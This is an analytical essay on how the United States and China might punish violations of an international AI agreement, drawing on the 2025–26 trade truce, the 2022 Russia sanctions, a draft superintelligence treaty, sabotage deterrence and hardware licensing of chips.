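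On 3 December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, to avoid endangering the truce. The planned sanctions were a response to a long hacking campaign known as Salt Typhoon. Hackers linked to China had targeted telecommunications companies around the world and a US state's Army National Guard network, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). The hackers also reportedly broke into the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance.

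The newspaper relied on unnamed American officials and other sources. In *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*, Reuters wrote that it could not immediately verify the report and that the White House had not responded. A week later, Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reported that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese cyberattacks on government agencies. That silence fits the report but does not prove that the trade truce was the reason. The administration may also have thought the sanctions would achieve little, since Chinese intelligence officers probably keep few assets in the United States.

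If the report is right, the United States detected an offence, knew who was responsible and held back mainly for economic reasons. There had been some punishment, as the Biden administration sanctioned a Chinese company over the hacking in January 2025. The hacking also broke no treaty, because none bans spying in peacetime, and the United States spies on foreign communications too. A government might respond more firmly if another country broke an agreement that it had negotiated and defended in public.

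A second decision that month is better documented. On 23 December, after an investigation of nearly a year, the US Trade Representative published a finding under American trade law that China was using unfair practices in the chip industry. But Bloomberg's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025) reported that the United States put off any additional tariffs until at least mid-2027.

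### New restrictions during the truce

In January 2026 the United States loosened its chip controls. It began to review applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). But in May it confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also needed licences for advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). In June, China put ten American companies on its export control list, including the owner of the only rare-earth mine in the United States (Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, *Weekly Review 32/2026*, 2026).

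In the autumn, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned both steps.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that exporters had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list took effect.

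A bigger American restriction took effect on 19 November. Chinese developers had been using data centres in other countries to rent advanced chips they could not import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. The limit equals roughly 760 H200 chips, far fewer than a leading developer needs. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

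The Treasury, which leads trade talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury officials presumably expected the truce to survive. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and talked of good relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they hugged briefly and held hands.

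The *Financial Times* had reported that Washington would not introduce major new export controls. If that was the policy in December 2025, it lasted less than a year. Self-deterrence seems to have delayed American restrictions and influenced which ones the government chose, but not prevented them. The Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* had predicted that each side would test how far it could take technology controls before the other retaliated.

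### Complaints about the truce itself

Each side also accuses the other of not keeping to the truce. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In a call on 6 November, he and the US Trade Representative told China's lead negotiator that Beijing had to deliver the rare earths and farm purchases it had promised. Bessent wrote that "progress depends on concrete results", according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). China complained in the same call about recent American trade restrictions.

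Neither side ended the truce over these complaints. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that week that the United States had extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027. On 9 November China also extended its suspension of the newer rare-earth controls to January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reported that China also kept its additional tariffs and port fees on hold, along with measures against 27 American companies and other organisations.

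Washington therefore protested China's alleged non-compliance but renewed the deal for two months. This may have been sensible, because China was keeping part of the deal and ending the truce would have brought back the October controls as well as American tariffs. An injured party to an AI agreement could reason the same way about a violation that seemed small.

### What each country could withhold

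If China or the United States broke an AI agreement, the other could impose the same kinds of restriction as a penalty. How soon the restrictions would hurt depends on what the violator has in stock.

| Measure | When it would start to hurt | Main harm to the violator | Main harm to the punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stops China renting chips abroad | Within days or weeks | Training on those chips stops | Foreign data centres lose customers and may buy fewer American chips |
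| US stops selling chips to China | Months later | Fewer chips for later models | Chip makers lose sales |
| China stops exporting rare earths and magnets | Within weeks | Car, electronics and weapons factories slow down | China loses a little income and may lose future customers |
| China stops buying farm goods | Next harvest | American farmers lose income | China pays more or relies on fewer suppliers |

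Only the ban on renting chips could directly interrupt a training run that had already begun. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas chips. But a developer that used chips inside China would keep training, and a government planning a violation would have good reason to keep the work there.

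The United States has also used up some of this leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell. Similarly, Iran had less to lose from snapback once American sanctions were back. An AI agreement might strengthen Washington's threat if it first restored China's access to some chips and made that access depend on compliance. Opponents would reply, with some justification, that China could use the extra chips to prepare to cheat.

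Chip makers and their investors would lose money from trade penalties, and they can influence the decision to impose them. Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or about 13 per cent of its revenue. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. In May the Trump administration dropped a planned worldwide licensing system for AI chips amid protests from the industry and allied governments.

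Investors in other companies could also lose money. On 10 October 2025, when Trump threatened the 100 per cent tariff, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.7 per cent. However, chip makers could gain if the United States responded to a Chinese violation by resuming training, because American developers would need more chips. They might therefore lobby against a ban on sales to China and for ending the agreement.

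### China as the punisher

The United States leads in AI, so Beijing might well be the government that has to respond to a violation. Restricting rare earths would cost China little directly, because it earns only a few billion dollars a year from exporting them and the magnets made from them. BOFIT reports an IEA estimate that full use of the restrictions would put about $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. Carmakers outside China could lose as much as $3 trillion, with more than 40 per cent of the losses in the United States, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *China's Export Controls Could Threaten $6.5 Trillion*. These figures measure production that depends on the supplies, so actual losses would probably be smaller if companies had stocks or found substitutes.

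China's threat to withhold rare earths gives it an advantage only until the United States retaliates. China sent about 15 per cent of its exports to the United States in 2024, and its banks and exporters rely on payments in dollars. Losing both the American market and access to dollars would hurt China far more than losing its income from magnets. China also needs American chips for some of its AI work. Its leaders could expect Washington to answer a rare-earth embargo by restricting all three, as Trump's tariff threat in October 2025 suggested.

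China has been more willing to punish weaker countries. In early 2026 it tightly restricted exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, including some rare earths. Its October 2025 controls, by contrast, applied worldwide and threatened manufacturers in Europe and Asia that had no part in the dispute. If Beijing wanted other states to help it enforce an AI agreement against Washington, it would need a narrower measure than the October controls.

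Withholding rare earths would also be a poor way to stop an American training run, because carmakers would close factories well before a developer ran out of chips. Beijing would have to hope that the damage to manufacturers persuaded the president to order the developer to stop. China's farm purchases also influence the president indirectly, through voters in farming states. After the Republicans lost seats in the November 2026 elections, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump at home. Such pressure got the affiliates rule suspended, but a president who believed that the model would decide the competition with China could compensate the farmers and keep going.

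China's leverage should shrink slowly as other countries open mines and factories. The G7 countries agreed in June 2026 that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60 per cent of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets. But the IEA expects planned refining capacity in the new supply chains to cover only about two thirds of mine output by 2035, and planned magnet production only one third. Each time China restricts supplies, it gives its customers another reason to pay for alternatives. Farrell and Newman warned that the United States could also push other countries towards alternatives if it overused its own chokepoints.

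### Russia in 2022

The strongest evidence against self-deterrence comes from Europe's response to the invasion of Ukraine. The European Union bought more than 40 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. Yet on 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion, Germany stopped the certification of Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline it had permitted despite the Salisbury poisoning.

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and agreed to cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT. The EU later banned Russian coal and most seaborne Russian oil. Inflation in the euro area reached 10.6 per cent in October 2022, largely because of energy prices, and Germany set aside up to €200 billion to help households and companies with their energy bills.

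The EU tried to limit the harm to its own economy by leaving pipeline gas out of its sanctions and keeping a Russian bank connected to SWIFT so that customers could pay for the gas. Russia then cut off much of the gas. Some of the hardship therefore came from Russian retaliation, which European governments had risked but not chosen. They still kept most of the sanctions.

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Western leaders had threatened severe sanctions for months. President Putin may not have believed the threats. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the West had responded with much milder measures, and Germany had gone on building pipelines. The sanctions imposed after the invasion did not make Russia withdraw either. Its economy shrank slightly in 2022 and grew the following year, partly because China and India bought the oil that Europe had stopped buying. The case shows that democracies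 will accept large economic losses to punish a violation of the UN Charter, but it is much weaker evidence that such punishment works.

### When trade ties restrain the punisher

The responses to the invasion of Ukraine and to Salt Typhoon probably differed mainly because the punishers had more at stake in Ukraine. European voters saw tanks crossing a border and refugees arriving at their railway stations, and neighbouring governments feared they might be next. Few Americans noticed any harm from the hackers in their telephone networks. In terms of the table example, the invasion made a response worth more than the lost trade, and the hacking evidently did not.

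The violator's size mattered too. Russia's economy in 2021 was about a tenth as large as China's. Western countries could do without most of what they bought from Russia, apart from energy and a few other commodities. China makes a far wider range of goods and has shown that it can shut down car factories within two months. A European government willing to give up Russian oil might hesitate to give up Chinese magnets, batteries and medicines all at once.

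Leverage should therefore matter more than self-deterrence when a smaller state breaks an AI agreement. A Gulf or South-East Asian country that hosted a forbidden training run would depend on American chips and probably on Chinese equipment, and either power could punish it with little harm to itself. Between the United States and China, self-deterrence is likely to matter more when the violation is small, disputed or easy to keep from the public. A state that misreported the size of a data centre might face little more than the complaints Washington made about soybeans.

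An open attempt to build a system that could give one country lasting military superiority would be closer to the invasion of Ukraine. The other country might then accept shortages, inflation and a stock market crash. But the violator would also value its gain more and could tolerate a heavier penalty. A secret attempt would not cause the public shock that helped European leaders in 2022, unless the government that discovered it quickly published convincing evidence.

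Each government can reduce the other's leverage by stockpiling supplies before a violation. If the United States held two years' worth of magnets, it could punish China with less fear of retaliation, but it could also break the agreement with less fear of punishment. A large Chinese stockpile of chips would be just as ambiguous. Each government would need other evidence to judge whether the other's stockpile was meant for enforcing the agreement or for breaking it.

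## What AI agreement proposals would do about a violator

Governments can already restrict trade without an AI agreement. An agreement could add penalties that do not exist yet, such as chips that stop working when a country breaks the rules, and could specify in advance who decides whether to use them. Most people who design such agreements have concentrated on detection instead.

### The gap in the research on verification

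In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compared ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres, from satellite images to chips that report their own use. They left enforcement to later researchers as a "separate important question", remarking only that a secret training run deserves a stronger response than small-scale chip smuggling. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a much longer catalogue of verification methods, put enforcement outside its scope.

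*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers enforcement only in a technical sense, which includes chip tracking, inspections and export controls. It leaves out the institution that would settle disputes and penalise violators. Its last resort for a monitored data centre is a complete shutdown, which is possible because the operator can cut the power to every chip from one place. That works against a company whose government wants to stop it, but if the government is the violator, it also gives the operator its orders.

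*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also sets enforcement aside, but it sketches what a government might do with inconclusive evidence. The government could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or company more closely, for instance by checking more chips or interviewing more staff. If that failed, it could ask for more intrusive checks, in which the suspect's own employees would read the confidential records first and foreign inspectors only later. In an extreme case, it could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.

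They also suggest partial penalties to deal with a state that splits one large violation into many small, doubtful ones. Suppose a state splits a forbidden project into ten parts, each worth 0.1 to it, and each part leaves its partners only 30 per cent sure that it cheated. If they punish only when they are 90 per cent sure, all ten parts go unpunished. If they impose 30 per cent of a penalty of 0.5 each time, the state loses 0.15 for each part, more than the 0.1 it gains, so the project is no longer worthwhile. But an innocent state with ten records that looked equally suspicious would receive the same penalties.

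Baker and colleagues list these responses to serious violations: breaking the agreement in return, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and launching cyber or military attacks. They hope the threat would be enough, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. Iklé saw that this mutual harm also makes a violator doubt the threat.

Their more practical suggestion, on attribution, is that an agreement could oblige governments and cloud companies to report violations on their own territory or computers. A government that failed to report a training run it could hardly have missed would then look complicit. In the invented data centre case, this would weaken the excuse that a private company had acted without the government's knowledge.

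### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for dealing with a violator is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the draft as an illustration in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and acknowledge that governments do not yet want anything like it.

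The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, or steps of arithmetic, about a quarter of what had already been used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Under the agreement, an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make the political decisions, and a technical body would handle monitoring. At declared sites, a training run that needs approval could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. The parties would presume that anyone who trained beyond the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This would avoid the arguments about purpose that weakened the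 Biological Weapons Convention.

Because the limit is low, a violation could be quick. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit, 1,000 chips about a month and 10,000 chips about three days. A run a thousand times larger than the limit, and presumably much more dangerous, would take 100,000 chips almost ten months.

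### A violation by one of the two powers

Suppose the American government obtains good evidence that China is training a forbidden model at an undeclared site. The table shows how the draft would handle this case. "Protective action" is the draft's term for sabotage, seizure of chips or military force to stop prohibited AI development.

| What Washington does | Rule | Could China block it? |
|---|---|---|
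| Raises its concern with China and the council | China must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days | No, but it could give a false explanation |
| Asks for a challenge inspection | The council must agree unanimously, and China must then open the site within 24 hours | Yes |
| Asks the council to find a violation, then to order closer monitoring, make China give up chips or call for sanctions | The council must agree unanimously | Yes |
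| Restricts trade, freezes assets or refuses visas | Washington decides alone | No, but it could retaliate |
| Appeals to the UN Security Council | Any permanent member can veto action | Yes |
| Takes protective action | Washington needs credible evidence, and the action must be necessary and proportionate | No, but it could fight back |

China could therefore block every collective step, but it could not stop the United States from acting alone. The United States could likewise block collective steps if China accused it. Each council member can also overrule the technical body, so an accused member could probably cancel an order to pause a training run or to switch off chips that inspectors could not check.

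Because both countries must agree, a suspicious American inspector can stop a training run at a declared site by refusing to sign, but China can stop an inspection of an undeclared site by voting against it.

China could use its vote to block the inspection without breaking the agreement. If the draft required China to admit inspectors, refusing would itself be a violation. Baker and colleagues note that other governments could then treat the refusal as a sign of a more serious violation, as they do in nuclear inspections.

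Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft lets a single objection stop an inspection, whereas the Convention requires a large majority of the council to object. They chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. However, if either of the two powers were accused, it could block any ruling against itself.

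The deadlines are sensible for large training runs, since five days is a small part of a ten-month run. But a run on 10,000 chips could reach the draft's limit before China's explanation was due.

The voting problem has no easy solution. With only two council members, taking away the accused's vote would let the accuser decide alone. Adding members would not help under a consensus rule, because each new member could also block a decision.

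A quota of inspections that don't require a vote might work better. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 a year in each country. If the United States and China could each use a share of these inspections without asking permission, the limit would discourage frivolous requests. This arrangement would produce better evidence, but the accused country could still block a penalty.

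### Force by one country alone

The draft's main threat against a great power is thus protective action by its rival. Except in emergencies, this should come after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking government would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker, as a member, could block any criticism.

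Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Most international lawyers limit that right to armed attacks that have happened or are about to happen, and training a model is neither. The parties' advance agreement would strengthen the legal case somewhat. But their promise not to retaliate would still not be very reliable, because keeping it would be up to a government that had just broken its promise about superintelligence.

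Supporters of writing the use of force into a treaty argue that governments would use it anyway if they feared extinction, and that saying so in the treaty makes the threat clearer. The precedents they cite include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, so bombing a data centre in either could start a nuclear war.

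Whether a leader would take that risk depends on how dangerous the AI project seems. Suppose an American president counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 and a war with China as a loss of 60, and thinks a strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting such a war. The expected loss from striking is 3. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the strike would reduce that to 4 per cent, the benefit is 6 and the president should strike. If the president thinks the original risk is only 2 per cent and the strike would reduce it to 0.8 per cent, the benefit is 1.2, which is less than the expected loss. Chinese leaders who thought the president was not very worried about AI would therefore have little reason to believe the threat.

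These articles would work much better against a smaller country. The United States and China could agree to inspect that country, impose sanctions or seize its chips, and it could do far less in return. Scher and colleagues write that their measures against the spread of AI chips focus mainly on countries outside the agreement. They also recognise the danger that members might run secret projects, and think leaders might one day have to weigh it against the risks of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

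### Leaving the agreement

A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to remove its large groups of chips and equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face protective action if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wanted these terms to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, a government that wanted to race would be unlikely to spend a year giving up the equipment it needed.

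The same rule would restrict the victim of a violation. If the United States caught China cheating and wanted to resume training, it would first have to give a year's notice and dispose of its own chips. Treaty law might let it suspend the agreement sooner because of China's breach, but the draft still largely rules out any response that depends on being ready to resume training. This follows from its premise that superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it, so a second forbidden project would only add to the danger. A government that did not fully share that belief would probably insist on an easier way to withdraw.

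### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would expect them to disable its project before it finished. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already described relations between the major powers, and they wanted governments to make it more stable, for instance by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

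The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate. Critics doubt the comparison. A country can retaliate with nuclear weapons after it is attacked, but sabotage has to work before the developer finishes training the model and copies it. By then, the saboteur must have found the project, judged how far along it is and damaged it badly enough.

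A government considering sabotage also has to decide which projects justify an attack. Companies improve their models a little at a time, so without an agreed limit, a rival government has no obvious moment to act. An early attack would hit a legal business, but by waiting the government may act too late. A treaty limit would make that choice easier, so sabotage may work better to enforce an agreement than to replace one.

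Sabotage may also only delay a project. In the earlier example of a race between two evenly matched states, a fully prepared state finished six months after the cheater. Sabotage would have to delay the cheater by six months to remove that lead. A two-month delay would leave the cheater four months ahead, and it would then know to protect its data centres better. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, had destroyed many Iranian centrifuges by 2010, but Iran kept adding more.

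Leaders may find covert sabotage easier to approve than an air strike because they can deny responsibility. But secrecy makes it a poor warning, because a government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run will not learn that its rivals punish violations.

Katzke and Futerman described the danger of such attacks in 2024. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence seriously risks war unless its rivals do not understand the stakes, cannot find the project or believe they can win the race themselves. A rival might attack data centres, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments should agree not to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on much the same fear to restrain governments. It might restrain them for years, but a single mistaken belief that a rival was about to build superintelligence could still start a war.

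### Chips that stop without permission

Hardware could also cut off a violator. With "offline licensing", each chip would contain a counter and a way to check digital signatures. An authority would issue a signed licence for a set amount of computing. The chip would count down as it worked and stop when the licence ran out, even if it had no internet connection. Alternatively, a chip could contain a fixed limit that blocked forbidden training without anyone having to make a further decision.

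*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares such controls with payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the worker is paid. Ordinary penalties are more like recovering unpaid tax. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include offline licensing and four include kill switches, which would let someone shut chips down on command.

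Whether a violator's chips can be shut down depends largely on whose permission is required. If both the United States and China must agree to a shutdown, whichever one is the violator will refuse. The draft has this weakness, because any power to disable chips remotely would belong to the council. If instead both must sign a licence to keep the chips running, either government can stop the other's chips by withholding its signature. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware, to prevent abuse, but this rule would also protect a violator.

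Scher and colleagues mention licences that need several parties' approval, and mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. They left both out of the main text to keep such measures to a minimum. They also mention placing important data centres in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if a party withdrew. The host would have to defy a great power to do so, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to put its best chips under foreign control.

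If a violator's chips needed regular licences from another government, that government could shut them down by not signing the next one. US aid to Pakistan ended in a similar way in 1990, when the president did not issue a required certificate. The chips would keep running until their current licence expired. If licences lasted 30 days and the government stopped signing at a random moment, that would take 15 days on average. Weekly licences would cut the average to three or four days, but they would also give a hostile or mistaken government a chance every week to shut down its rival's economy.

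Withholding a signature would do the punishing country little harm until the violator withheld its own. By then, both countries might have AI in their hospitals, banks and power grids. Fear of losing those services could deter a government from punishing a violation as much as from committing one. Governments would be more reluctant to use a permanent kill switch than to withhold a licence, because nobody could undo a mistake.

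Armed forces would resist these locks, since an enemy could use them at the start of a war. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites, so a government planning to cheat might prefer to do it there.

Chips without locks are another problem. According to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands or even millions of the rest have no known owner. A secret project could use those chips, or a government could try to remove the locks from newer chips it physically controls. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around the technical checks built into or attached to chips until much more research and testing has been done.

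### Exclusion from trade

The draft would bar members from selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members. This would give smaller countries a strong reason to join and obey. The United States and China could apply the same restriction to each other after a violation, but as earlier sections showed, most trade penalties would work too slowly to interrupt a training run.

Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, including closer inspections and suspended access to each other's markets. This would reduce arguments over what a violator deserved, but it would not guarantee that officials imposed the penalty, as the late American sanctions after the Salisbury poisoning showed.

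| Response to a violation by a great power | Speed | Cost to the punisher | Risk of war | Political decision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties from the draft's council | None if the accused objects | Depends on the penalty | Low | Agreement of both powers |
| Covert sabotage | Days to months, if the saboteur has already gained access | Low unless the victim retaliates | Moderate | A secret order by one government |
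| Air strikes | Hours to days | Potentially enormous | Very high | An order by one government |
| Withheld chip licences | Days to weeks | High if the violator does the same | Low to moderate | None to let a licence expire, but officials must resist pressure to renew it |
| Exclusion from trade | Usually months | High | Low | Repeated decisions by one or more governments |

These ratings are rough because nobody has used most of these measures against a great power's AI industry. Withholding licences seems to combine speed and safety best, provided the locks work. It also requires the most preparation, since manufacturers would have to build the locks into a large share of the world's chips before the violation. Sabotage and strikes would not need the manufacturers' cooperation.

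### The argument over AI arms control in 2026

Some critics think the United States should not sign an AI agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants a treaty so that it can cheat while the United States obeys. In their view, American courts and officials would enforce the rules at home, but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced them in China. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about but lacked the will to punish.

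The record of weak responses supports part of this argument. The United States eventually abandoned the SALT II limits and the INF Treaty over Soviet and Russian violations, so an American government can stop obeying a treaty that its rival has broken. But leaving the INF Treaty took years, and a similar delay could give China a decisive lead in AI. The evidence that China would cheat is less direct. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on its behaviour under trade agreements and on its political system, neither of which can show what it would do if its own leaders feared an AI catastrophe.

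They would rather deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people for as long as possible, and they cite estimates that the West's control of key supplies could last between five and ten years. Denial also requires enforcement, and they admit that it leaks. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Finke estimates that American models were only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026, after more than three years of chip controls. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but they have not removed the competition that a treaty would try to manage.

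Dodge and Hochberg also think AI is almost impossible to verify, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains this argument.) The objection is strong against a rule on how people may use a model, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

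Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked in the past. That may be true of a secret government project, but it does not fit the present industry very well, because companies train their most powerful models to sell them. Daley's view lies between the two. He considers a large group of chips fairly easy to observe, but the same chips may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and inspectors could learn about all three uses.

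Katzke and Futerman's case for light enforcement works only if both governments fear a race, and Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails suggests he is more worried about losing one. They also warn that even a successful project would concentrate extreme power among the people who controlled it. Most citizens would have reason to fear that, but a leader who expected to be in control might find it attractive.

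Daley worries mainly about how verification and politics affect each other. A country that fears spying will restrict inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the country fear spying even more. After a suspected violation, a government that did not want to punish China could also cite the doubt, much as the Carter administration cited the Vela panel. Daley recommends that experts from both sides test the monitoring methods and publish their error rates before a dispute begins, which would make it harder to invent technical objections later.

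He also insists on early detection, because other governments can no longer prevent a forbidden run once the developer has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

Daley's example is a more modest agreement than Scher and colleagues propose. The United States and China would each declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but they could keep developing AI. Each would give up less and gain less by cheating, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter violations. A violation would also be easier to prove, because inspectors would only have to show that an undeclared large run had taken place. Daley accepts that this agreement would not appeal to a country that expected its lead to become permanent, since an early warning would mainly help its rival catch up.
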